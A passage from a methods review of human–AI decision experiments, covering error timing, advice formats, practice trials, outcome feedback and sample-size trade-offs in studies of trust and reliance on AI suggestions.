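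Those final judgements suggest a real order effect, though a less certain one. Experts who had seen the correct labels first gave higher estimates of the AI's overall accuracy (p < 0.001). On a trust questionnaire given at the same point, the difference between the two orders was not quite significant for experts and novices combined (p = 0.055). Participants only rated the AI's labels and explanations and made no decisions with its help, so the experiment measured trust, not reliance.

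Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, used a task closer to a real decision. Students checked whether kitchen staff had followed rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards, with the help of an AI that searches cooking videos. The AI recognised the objects in four of the rules well and those in another four badly. Among the 110 students analysed, those who saw the AI's strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, by about half a standard deviation. But the students who saw its weaknesses first underestimated how well it recognised the objects it was good at. Explanations of the AI's search results did not significantly change either outcome.

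The researchers attribute the extra errors to overreliance after a good start. That is plausible, but they counted wrong answers across all the rules rather than how often students accepted a wrong search result. Students who started with the rules the AI handled well also reached the difficult rules last, when they may have been tired or rushing to finish.

Results from other experiments are mixed on whether early or late errors matter more. *When Algorithms Err* (2023), which reports two experiments, found that a large early error substantially and persistently reduced people's reliance on a predictive algorithm, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing advice, and found that trust fell after both early and late errors.

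Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found signs of recency instead. Their 364 Prolific participants saw 14 images with either no error or a single error placed first, last or somewhere in between. The researchers warn that a designer could raise trust just by putting correct outputs at the end. Participants rated their trust only once, after the final image, when an error on that image was still fresh. This timing suits detecting a recency effect but gives little evidence of whether the effect lasts.

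### Larger samples and smaller effects

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied order effects across longer stretches of work. They analysed data from 153 Mechanical Turk workers who checked boxes that an AI had supposedly drawn around faces, in three rounds of 30 images. Across the rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%, but everyone saw 18 errors. About half the participants could also correct the boxes, and the researchers told them that the AI would learn from their corrections.

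Participants noticed whether the AI was getting better or worse, but their trust at the end did not differ detectably between the three orders. Whichever order they saw, people who corrected the boxes trusted the AI less than people who only marked them right or wrong. The researchers suggest that the effort of correcting errors makes them more memorable. This difference in trust may not be reliable, because a follow-up that kept accuracy at 80% throughout found no significant effect of correcting boxes on trust among 107 people, some of them from the original experiment (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*).

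Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, adapted the face task for two larger experiments on Prolific, with 359 and 354 participants. They blurred the photographs so that some faces were hard to find. After six warm-up trials, participants had six seconds per image to confirm the AI's box or move it onto the face. The first experiment had one session of 40 images. The second had two sessions of 40, and the researchers told participants that the AI had received an update in between. The AI's accuracy in each part was:

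| Order | Experiment 1, first 20 images | Experiment 1, last 20 images | Experiment 2, first session | Experiment 2, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 40% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Falling | 80% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

Pesenti and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the AI's box that the participant's final box covered. In the first experiment, order affected agreement only when the AI's box was wrong and the face was hard to find. Average agreement on those images was 0.19 in the rising order, where most errors came early, and 0.24 in the other two orders. They interpreted this as a small primacy effect, in which early errors made people slightly less willing to accept the AI's boxes.

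Someone who placed every box perfectly would still have scored about 0.125 for agreement with the wrong boxes, because half of those boxes already covered a quarter of the face. Above that baseline, people who met the errors early agreed with wrong boxes roughly half as much as the others did (0.065 against 0.115). The difference of 0.05 is small in absolute terms because people rarely accepted wrong boxes in any order.

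The timing of the wrong boxes also complicates the comparison. In the rising order, 12 of the 16 wrong boxes came in the first half of the session, and in the falling order 12 came in the second half. People in the rising order may have rejected more wrong boxes because they saw most of them before they got tired. The constant group's result counts somewhat against this explanation. Its wrong boxes were split evenly between the two halves, so tiredness should have put its score between those of the other two groups, but it also scored 0.24.

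The second experiment avoids the problem because everyone judged the same images in the same order in the second session. Agreement in that session was about the same whether the AI had been 40%, 60% or 80% accurate in the first (0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, respectively). Accuracy on images with wrong boxes differed by only two points between the 40% and 80% groups, and the researchers say this may be noise.

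Stated trust did not depend on order in either experiment. On the 7-point scale, the rising and falling groups in the first experiment averaged 3.06 and 3.13. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +0.3, so the experiment rules out all but a small effect on this measure.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ greatly in how bad the start was and how many people saw it. The fourth column gives the smallest difference between two orders (in standard deviations) that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting.

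| Experiment | AI's accuracy after a bad start | People per order | Detectable difference | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues, insects, experts only | 0%, then 100% | 27–28 | 0.76 | On trust and estimated accuracy |
| Nourani and colleagues, kitchen rules | Weaknesses, then strengths | 53–57 | 0.53 | On errors and estimated accuracy |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, faces | 70%, 80%, then 90% | about 51 | 0.55 | None detected on trust |
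| Pesenti and colleagues, blurred faces, one session | 40%, then 80% | 119 | 0.36 | Small on agreement, none detected on trust |

Honeycutt and colleagues found no order effect, but this is weak evidence against one, because they could easily have missed an effect of a third of a standard deviation. The two positive results also come from small samples. When an experiment can reliably detect only large effects, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The insect experiment also used 21 errors in a row, which almost never happens by chance, even with an AI that is wrong half the time.

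Differences in task and expertise probably matter as much as sample size. For early errors to change later decisions, people have to notice the errors, and they also have to be unsure enough later on to lean on the AI. The insect novices did not notice. People looking at a clear photograph of a face notice immediately, but they can see where the face is and have little use for the AI's opinion. This fits the blurred-face results, where an effect on agreement appeared only on the hard images. (Participants covered 62% of the face on hard images and 88% on easy ones.)

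Without outcome feedback, participants in the biography experiment, like the novices, rarely find out that a suggestion was wrong, so error timing may matter little. If the researchers show the correct answer after every trial, each early error becomes obvious while the biographies remain hard, and timing may matter much more.

Control over the AI's output is another possible explanation. In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of an error no longer had a significant effect once people had more control over how to use the predictions. All of Pesenti and colleagues' participants could move the AI's boxes, so a bad box took them only a few seconds to fix. But in Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment, the order made no detectable difference even to people who could not correct the boxes, so control is unlikely to be the full explanation.

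Pesenti and colleagues suggest that there may also have been no effect between sessions because people reset their expectations when they hear that the AI has changed. Their second experiment is therefore informative about software that announces its updates, but a poor guide to studies in which participants believe they are working with the same AI throughout.

### Advice at once or after a first answer

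In a one-step format, participants see the AI's suggestion together with the case. In a two-step format, which most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used, they answer first, then see the suggestion and may revise their answer. The usual argument for two steps is that people who see the suggestion at the start may anchor on it, since they tend to stay close to the first piece of information they receive. However, the two-step format may lead them to anchor on their own first answer instead.

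Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the two formats on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Eleven used the one-step format and eight used the two-step format. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. The software showed the images in two series of 20 and shuffled the order within each series separately for each radiologist.

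The radiologists' final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings with one step and 89% with two (one-sided p = 0.04). These figures mean little on their own because the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so someone who marked every finding as absent would also have agreed with it 89% of the time. Among the flagged findings, which are more informative, radiologists marked 71% as present with one step and 65% with two.

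Fogliato and colleagues also used the 60% cutoff to estimate how much a flag influenced people. Findings that the AI scored at 59% and 61% confidence should look much the same on the X-ray, but only the second is flagged. At the cutoff, the chance that a radiologist marked a finding as present jumped by 24 percentage points in the one-step group and by 11 in the two-step group. Most of the smaller jump probably reflects the particular findings on either side of the cutoff, because radiologists in the two-step group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that had initially disagreed with the AI. The extra 13 points in the one-step group are therefore the better estimate of the effect of seeing the flags right away.

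Greater influence barely improved accuracy. Radiologists were right on 91% of findings with one step and 90% with two, while the AI alone was right on 94%. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the one-step group did slightly better than the two-step group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%).

The two formats took about equally long, which surprised the researchers. Radiologists found the advice useful on 36% of images with one step and 17% with two, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant. The whole comparison had limited power, and before the analysis the researchers estimated about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. Earlier experiments with lay participants, which Fogliato and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. One found slightly better predictions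 when people answered first, another found no difference, and a third found less reliance on wrong advice.

### What each format can measure

If participants answer only once, after seeing the AI's advice, researchers cannot tell whether a person who agrees with the AI followed it or would have given the same answer anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Its 95 participants (47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific) judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. The AI was right on 80% of the cases. When it was wrong and showed only its verdict, the trained tutors gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time and the Prolific participants 76%.

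By the usual definition, those are the rates of overreliance. But the two groups got 52% and 54% of such cases wrong without any AI, so the AI's wrong advice added about 14 and 22 points. The rest of the errors would have happened anyway. A one-step experiment needs unaided answers to the same kinds of cases, from the same people or a separate group, for its overreliance rate to be a useful measure of the AI's influence.

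A two-step format records each person's answer before they see the advice, so researchers can count how often people switched to a correct suggestion and how often they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Researchers can also time the two decisions separately, which let Fogliato and colleagues see that radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output once they had made up their minds.

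However, these counts rest on few trials. Suppose a participant is right on 70% of biographies, the AI is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens on 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of trials, or 7.6 out of 20. The participant is right on only 2.8 of those. Each person thus has about three chances to abandon a correct answer, so an individual's rate is almost meaningless and even a group average needs many people.

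The first answer is also an imperfect measure of unaided performance. People who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer, or they may have learned something from the advice on earlier cases. Giving a second answer also lets them look at the case again, which could improve accuracy even without advice. To separate the effect of this second look from the effect of the advice, researchers can ask another group to review their answers without seeing any advice.

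The best format for estimating the AI's benefit is the one people will use in practice. If a loan officer will see the risk score as soon as the file opens, a two-step experiment would probably underestimate both the help and the harm. Two steps are realistic if the software acts as a second reader and shows its opinion only after a doctor has signed off. They also suit researchers who mainly want to study how people weigh advice against their own judgement, as long as the result is not presented as the effect of advice that is always on screen. Researchers who want to compare the formats should assign each person to only one, because the habit of answering first could carry over to trials where the advice appears at once.

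### Placing the errors

In a typical panel experiment, the placement of errors will probably shift the results by a few points at most. Controlling it takes only a few lines of code, though, so there is little reason to leave it to chance and even less to use one fixed order.

**Spreading errors evenly over the block gives participants more similar first impressions of the AI.** If the software shuffles 16 right and 4 wrong suggestions across the whole block, 28% of participants will see no error in the first five trials, 47% will see one, and 25% will see two or more. This variation adds noise but does not bias the comparison between conditions. The software can instead divide the block into four runs of five trials, put one wrong suggestion in each run, and shuffle the order within the run. If participants get outcome feedback, some may notice that every run contains one error. Using runs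 of ten trials with two errors each makes the pattern harder to spot.

**Drawing a new image order for each person helps separate the effect of error timing from that of the image sequence.** Pesenti and colleagues shuffled the images once per condition and showed everyone in that condition the same order. Their groups therefore differed both in when the errors came and in which image followed which, and adding participants cannot separate the two. With an effect as small as 0.05, one awkward run of images could affect the result.

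Honeycutt and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their 2026 paper. In one experiment, 144 Mechanical Turk workers judged an AI's classifications of textbook passages in a fixed order, and their estimates of its accuracy rose from round to round although it was always 80%. The researchers repeated the experiment with 94 students and rotated the three sets of passages through every possible order. Estimates still rose, so the fixed order had not created the whole effect, but the round explained only 4.5% of the variance, down from about 17%. The fixed order may have exaggerated the rise, or the students may have responded differently from the Mechanical Turk workers.

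**The AI's errors should be comparable between conditions**, with the same number of errors, in the same parts of the block and on cases of similar difficulty. Researchers who simulate the AI can choose which cases it gets wrong and vary them from person to person. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues varied the error rate (10%, 30% or 50%) separately from task difficulty (easy or hard). Their 577 participants used the AI less after seeing more errors. If one condition had both more errors and harder cases, researchers could not tell which had made people use the AI less.

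Errors that people see before the main task can also affect how much they rely on the AI. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) gave people an exercise in finding an AI's flaws before they used it to detect fake reviews. The exercise was meant to help them rely on the AI appropriately, but they relied on it less, possibly because they saw its weaknesses so early.

**It is better not to guarantee that the AI's first suggestions are correct.** Chen and colleagues did this for the first five tasks in each condition, so that early errors would not reduce people's confidence in the AI. The worry is reasonable, but the rule changes what the experiment measures. With four errors in 20 tasks, the first error comes at task 4.2 on average if errors are placed at random, and at task 8.2 under this rule. The AI is right on 100% of the first five tasks and 73% of the other 15. Someone who copied every suggestion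 would therefore seem to get worse during the block, even though their behaviour had not changed.

The rule also means that every measurement of overreliance comes after at least five correct suggestions, while measurements of underreliance start with the first task. Chen and colleagues can still compare their types of explanation fairly, since the rule applied to all of them. Their overall rates of overreliance may be too high, but they can't estimate by how much because no participants saw early errors. The experiment describes how people respond after five correct suggestions in a row, a start that an AI that is right 80% of the time would give only about a third of new users (0.8⁵ = 33%).

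To test the effect of first impressions, researchers can randomly assign half the participants to an error-free start and half to two or three early errors, then give everyone the same final cases and advice, as in Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment. Apart from chance, any difference in reliance on the final advice comes from the early errors. This difference also shows how much the main estimate depends on an error-free start.

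## Instructions, practice trials and feedback

In the biography experiment, the instructions, quiz and four practice trials take only a few minutes, but they affect how well participants do the main task and how much they trust the AI. If participants can fail the quiz or the practice trials, these steps also affect who ends up in the sample.

### Three purposes of practice

Practice can teach people how to use the interface, how to do the task, or when the AI is right. Each purpose calls for different trials:

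| What people learn | AI's suggestions | Correct answers | Trials | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interface | As in the main task | Hidden | 2 to 4 | Matter little while answers stay hidden |
| The task | None | After every trial | Dozens or more | None, as the AI is absent |
| When the AI is right | On every trial | After every trial | Dozens or more | As frequent as in the main task, and on the same kinds of cases |

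Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, introduced their interface in stages. Their 69 participants played city managers who had to forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The four practice rounds began without advice, then added one AI and finally a second, and 32 main rounds followed. Four practice rounds are enough for participants to learn the screens, but not to learn much about forecasting or which AI deserves more weight.

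Practice trials meant to teach the interface can also give participants information about the AI's accuracy. The biography participants do four practice trials mainly to get used to the screen, but they also see four suggestions and learn whether each was right. Researchers who want only interface practice can hide the correct answers or replace the suggestions with placeholder text.

### What a few practice trials suggest about the AI

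In five practice trials with an AI that is right 80% of the time, a third of participants see no errors, 41% see one, and 26% see two or more. After the same practice, some participants have therefore seen an AI that was always right, while others have seen one that was right 60% of the time or less.

Participants mostly need to know whether to give way when they disagree with the AI, and five trials are even less informative about that. Suppose a participant is right on 70% of biographies and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. The AI is better in the long run, but there is a 50% chance that it will do no better than the participant on a practice set of five biographies. The table shows how slowly this improves:

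| Practice trials | Chance that the AI makes no error | Typical gap between the AI's apparent and true accuracy | Chance that the AI does no better than the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 18 points | 50% |
| 20 | 1% | 9 points | 29% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 4 points | 6% |

The easiest remedy is to choose the practice set instead of drawing it at random, so that in a set of five, every participant sees four right suggestions and one wrong one. Researchers can also tell participants that the AI is right on 80% of biographies like these.

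Neither remedy shows people which biographies the AI gets wrong. If it often mistakes teachers with doctorates for professors, participants need to see several such errors before they can spot the pattern, and an AI that is 80% accurate takes about 25 trials to make five errors. Including extra errors in a shorter set saves time but makes the AI look worse than it is. An exercise by He and colleagues in finding an AI's flaws may have reduced reliance for that reason. Researchers who include extra errors should tell participants that the practice cases are unusually hard for the AI and give its normal accuracy.

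### Practice with hundreds of trials

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes a much longer course of practice. Three hundred novices from Mechanical Turk looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They went through four stages:

1. They studied 40 labelled examples.
2. They judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one.
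3. They judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction after each one in place of the correct answer.
4. They judged 180 with neither.

Participants classified 67% to 70% of cells correctly in the second stage, depending on the group, and 70% to 74% in the last, while the AI classified about 94% correctly. All three groups improved by about 3 percentage points, which understates the learning because the second-stage average includes trials on which people had already improved. Every group saw the AI, so the design cannot show how much of the gain came from it and how much from the earlier correct answers.

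One group saw the AI's predictions only as "blast" or "non-blast", another saw probabilities that matched the AI's high accuracy, and the third saw more cautious probabilities. Only the third group became better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closer to how often they were right. They improved by giving less extreme answers in general, not by learning which cells were difficult. In a hundred trials with an AI but without being shown the correct answers, people changed their overall confidence but learned little about when to be confident.

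Tsuchiya and Baba gave participants three practice cases with correct answers before 50 predictions. If novices still misclassify more than a quarter of blood cells after 100 trials with answers, three cases are unlikely to teach anyone to predict reoffending, so they serve only as practice with the interface. That is enough for a study of people who are new to both the task and the AI, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about experienced users, because participants may still be learning the task during the trials that the researchers analyse.

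Long practice also lengthens the session. The blood-cell participants made 380 judgements in a median of 48 minutes because each image takes only seconds. A biography takes about half a minute, so 100 practice trials would add 50 minutes to a 25-minute session. Researchers who want practised participants may do better to recruit people who already know the task.

### The same practice in every condition

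Practice with the AI complicates the comparison with an unaided group. If everyone practises with the AI, the unaided group may learn from it. If only the AI group gets this extra practice, that group also gets more practice at the task.

In a between-participants version of the biography experiment, both groups could practise on the same 20 biographies and see the same correct answers, but only the AI group would see the AI's suggestions. The groups would then differ only in their experience of the AI, which is part of what the researchers want to test. With counterbalanced blocks, practice with the AI should come directly before the AI block, so that people who start unaided have not yet used it. An equal amount of practice without the AI should come before the unaided block.

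### Outcome feedback and missing synergy

Some researchers think that a lack of opportunities to learn explains one of the field's best-known results, that people working with an AI do worse on average than the better of the two working separately. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers and put this shortfall at 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). People with an AI still did better than people alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). The first comparison measures synergy and the second measures augmentation. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

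In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the same 74 papers and recorded what participants had been able to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice trials, a median of 30 main trials and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback in any condition, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. Practice was more common than feedback. According to the supplement, 155 of the 370 effect sizes came from experiments with practice trials.

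They then compared synergy with and without feedback:

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Across all studies, synergy was 0.34 higher with feedback (−0.01 to 0.69). The evidence for this difference is weak, because the data are only 2.4 times as probable if feedback matters as if it does not. Among conditions with explanations, the difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94) and this ratio was 21. Among conditions without explanations, the ratio was 0.59, which is slight evidence against a difference.

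Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, because they can then learn which explanations go with good advice. This is plausible and would explain why explanations looked useless in the original analysis. But the positive estimate comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Judging by the supplement's descriptions, only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations.

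Berger and colleagues warn that the evidence is correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, so those that gave it may differ in other ways, such as how good people were at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found synergy of +0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI outperformed people, a larger gap than any in the table. Berger and colleagues checked such alternatives by adding the original paper's moderators to the model alongside feedback, and the direction of the effect held in all 12 models. These checks help, but they cannot rule out much with only ten feedback studies.

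### Experiments that vary feedback

Two experimental papers outside that set show that feedback changes how people use advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. They used the fifth to measure how much participants trusted it by then.

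When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a helpful record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with an unhelpful record 21%. Without correct answers, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so people could not tell the two apart. The difficulty of the questions is enough to explain this, because people who do not know an answer cannot easily judge advice about it. A separate group of students had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, which is no better than guessing between two options.

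The first two experiments used psychology students and compared feedback with no feedback across separate samples. The third varied both feedback and helpfulness within one experiment and found the same pattern. Four conversations were enough to tell the AIs apart because one was always right and the other was always wrong. Telling an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time would take far longer.

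*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) measured how far people moved their own prediction towards the AI's. In both experiments that tested it, outcome feedback increased this shift by about 0.3 standard deviations. Making the AI's reasoning easier to interpret had a smaller effect, which depended on how the researchers calculated the shift. Adding feedback alone can therefore change how much participants rely on the AI.

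### Decisions without prompt feedback

Many real decisions bring no quick feedback. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Wolczynski and colleagues withheld feedback on the financial decisions in their study to mirror professional settings where it comes late or not at all. Jones and colleagues conclude from the same fact that people in such settings may keep trusting a bad AI.

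This weakens the case for giving feedback in every experiment. In a study of how loan officers will use a risk score, showing the correct answer after each trial would let participants learn something that loan officers cannot, and the result would probably be too favourable. Leaving feedback out would be a mistake in a study of programmers, who can run the AI's code and see whether it works.

A radiologist may train on scans with known diagnoses and then work for months without hearing how most cases turned out. An experiment can copy this by showing correct answers during practice and hiding them in the main task. Experimenters can also tell participants how well they did at the end of each block, without revealing which of the AI's suggestions were wrong.

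Researchers who want to know whether feedback matters should assign it at random, but this requires a larger sample. In a between-participants experiment, detecting a 6-point difference in the AI's benefit between people with and without feedback takes four times as many participants as detecting a 6-point benefit. For the biography experiment, that means about 530 people instead of 133.

### When a wrong decision counts as a bias

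Participants who never learn how good the AI is will make mistakes with it, and researchers often describe those mistakes as bias. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that calling them bias is justified only if a perfectly rational person given the same information as the participants could have worked out the best answer.

Suppose a participant in the biography task disagrees with the AI. As before, the participant is right on 70% of biographies and the AI on 80%, with unrelated errors. The AI is then right in 24 of every 38 disagreements (63%), so the best response is to switch to its answer. If the AI were right on only 60% of biographies, it would be right in 18 of every 46 disagreements (39%), and the best response would be for participants to keep their own answer. Participants who don't know the AI's accuracy can't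 tell which situation they are in, so calling them biased for staying or switching wrongly assumes that they knew it.

The argument also changes how to interpret an overreliance rate. If participants cannot tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones, their best policy in this example is to follow all of them, which gives an overreliance rate of 100%. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing participants' performance with the best attainable performance instead of a perfect score.

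To meet their standard, researchers have to tell participants which answers are possible, how answers will be scored, how often each answer is correct, and how the AI's suggestions relate to the truth, which is usually the hardest to convey. Stating the AI's accuracy may be enough in a simple task, and labelled examples can convey more complicated patterns. Feedback on every trial also works in principle, but people need many trials because each one teaches them little. The blood-cell researchers met much of this standard by telling participants that half the cells were blasts, that the AI was right about 94% of the time, and that the bonus rewarded confident answers if they were right and sharply penalized them if they were wrong.

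Few experiments meet the standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers set a task with correct answers and drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and three of those 10 did so in only some conditions. The two coders split the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so the count could be slightly off, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

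Even the studies that gave people enough information rarely compared their decisions with the best attainable performance. Some studies also gave inaccurate information, usually by telling participants how accurate the AI had been on its test data and then showing them cases on which it was more or less accurate. With feedback, participants can see that the stated figure is wrong. In the biography experiment, 16 of the 20 suggestions are right, so the instructions can truthfully give the AI's accuracy as 80%.

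An experiment that fails this standard can still be useful. If real users know nothing about an AI's accuracy, it helps to know that equally uninformed participants accept 75% of its errors. This result shows how people act when they lack information. It isn't evidence that they reason badly, and telling them the AI's accuracy may be enough to fix the problem.

### Checking that people understood the instructions

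Information helps only if people take it in. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013) found this when they tried to reproduce a classic laboratory experiment on learning in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*. Participants sorted eight simple figures into two categories and saw after each answer whether they were right. The rule in the easiest problem depended on a single feature, such as colour, and the rules in the other five were more complicated.

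Mechanical Turk workers learned the easy rule about as fast as people in the laboratory. They took nearly twice as long on most of the other rules, and many never found the rule in 240 trials. Crump and colleagues first tried higher pay, which did not significantly change the error rate. Then they noticed from the questionnaire that some workers had thought the rule changed between blocks.

In the next experiment, 200 workers had to pass a quiz before they could start, with questions such as whether the rule would change between blocks and whether it was possible to get everything right. Anyone who made a mistake had to return to the instructions and retake the quiz until every answer was correct. Learning on two of the four problems tested came close to the laboratory results, but the other two remained harder for the online workers. The quiz was probably the main reason for the improvement,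 but the researchers did not assign it at random and changed the figures at the same time.

Participants in an experiment on AI advice may wrongly believe that the AI learns from their answers, that the second block uses a different AI, or that they lose money by disagreeing with it. A quiz should target beliefs like these, which would change people's decisions. A question such as "Can the AI be wrong?" is also a warning, so it should appear in every condition that includes the AI.

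Researchers also have to decide what happens to people who fail:

- **Send them back to the instructions until they pass**, as Crump and colleagues did. This keeps the sample intact but lets guessers through. With three yes-or-no questions, someone clicking at random passes one attempt in eight. The software should record the number of attempts.
- **Allow a fixed number of attempts.** *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about car listings, allowed two. Twelve people failed both, and the final sample was 240.
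- **Exclude them after one failure**, as in the biography experiment. This is the strictest rule, and it removes some people who misread a question but would have understood the task.

Any rule that excludes people should apply before random assignment where possible, so that it affects all conditions alike. If the conditions need different instructions, as in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, sending people back to the instructions is safer than excluding them.

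### Practising until people reach a standard

Practice trials can show that participants are able to follow the instructions, not just repeat them in a quiz. In *Omit needless words*, Matthews and Folivi (2023) showed Prolific participants a page of text for two seconds and asked whether a sentence in bold had more or fewer than 17 words. After 20 practice trials with feedback, the software tested whether each person was performing better than chance (*p* < 0.001). Those who passed went on to the main task. The others kept practising, and the experiment ended for anyone who had not passed after 60 trials.

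With two possible answers, the test requires 18 correct out of 20. Someone who guesses gets 18 or more with a probability of 0.0002, while 17 or more has a probability of 0.0013, which is just too high. The rule almost never lets a guesser through at the first test, but it stops many people who are trying:

| True accuracy | Chance of passing after 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.02% |
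| 70% | 4% |
| 75% | 9% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

The chance of passing later depends on how the program counts trials. If it judges each new set of 20 trials separately, a person with a true accuracy of 75% has three chances and a 25% probability of passing at least one of them. If it counts all trials so far, the requirement falls to 43 out of 60, and the same person meets it about three quarters of the time. Researchers who use such a rule should report which method the program used.

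Matthews and Folivi avoided most of the problem by using only the easiest sentences for practice, those with 10 or 24 words. Nearly anyone who understands the task and pays attention can tell those lengths from 17 words. All 88 people who passed the practice did better than chance in the main task, which included harder lengths too.

The same rule would distort the biography experiment if the practice biographies were as hard as the main ones. Suppose participants' true accuracy averages 70%, with the 10-point spread assumed earlier. Only about 11% of them would pass after 20 trials, and the true accuracy of those who passed would average about 83%. The AI, at 80%, would therefore be more accurate than the average recruit but less accurate than the average person admitted to the main experiment. Because synergy tends to appear when people outperform the AI, a strict practice rule could produce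 synergy that would not appear among ordinary users.

Researchers who want to screen out inattentive people should base the pass mark on easy cases done without the AI. Those who want people to learn the task should give everyone the same number of practice trials and keep everyone in the study. In either case, they need to record how many people start the practice, how many pass at each test and how many run out of trials. Matthews and Folivi acknowledge that they don't have these figures, so their 88 participants could be nearly everyone who began or a small part of them.

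## How many trials and how long a session

Participants in the biography study each judge 40 biographies, which takes about 20 minutes of a 25-minute session. For the same money, the researchers could recruit more people and give each fewer biographies, or the reverse. Extra trials make each person's score more precise, but they also give people time to learn, get tired or change how they use the AI.

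### More people or more trials

Suppose *N* people do *k* trials each. Their true accuracy has a standard deviation of σ_b between people, and single trials vary around a person's own average with a standard deviation of σ_w. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, give the standard deviation of participants' scores as √(σ_b² + σ_w²/*k*). Dividing by √*N* gives the standard error of the group's mean accuracy:

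Standard error = √(σ_b²/*N* + σ_w²/(*Nk*))

More people reduce both terms, but more trials reduce only the second. When people are right about 70% of the time, σ_w is about 45 points, because each trial is simply right or wrong. With 100 people and a σ_b of 10 points:

| Trials per person | σ_b²/*N* | σ_w²/(*Nk*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.03 | 1.74 points |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.29 points |
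| 60 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.16 points |

Increasing the number of trials per person from 30 to 60 lowers the standard error by only 0.13 points, and no number of trials can bring it below 1 point. Doubling the number of people instead, with 30 trials each, lowers it to 0.92 points.

Measuring overreliance takes longer sessions than measuring accuracy, because only the trials where the AI is wrong count towards it. Suppose overreliance varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points and the AI is wrong on one biography in five. With 100 people who use the AI throughout, the standard error of mean overreliance is 3.0 points after 20 biographies (four AI errors), 2.6 after 40 and 2.4 after 60.

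Each extra participant also costs time for consent, instructions and practice. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, worked out how many measurements per person give the most power for a fixed budget when researchers compare two groups. In the notation used here, the answer is:

*k* = (σ_w/σ_b) × √(fixed time per person / time per trial)

The biography participants spend about 5 minutes on everything except the main task and half a minute on each biography, so the best number is 4.5 × √10, or about 14. The next table spends the same 5,000 minutes of participants' time in four ways:

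| Biographies per person | People | Standard error of the difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 667 | 1.7 points |
| 14 | 417 | 1.5 points |
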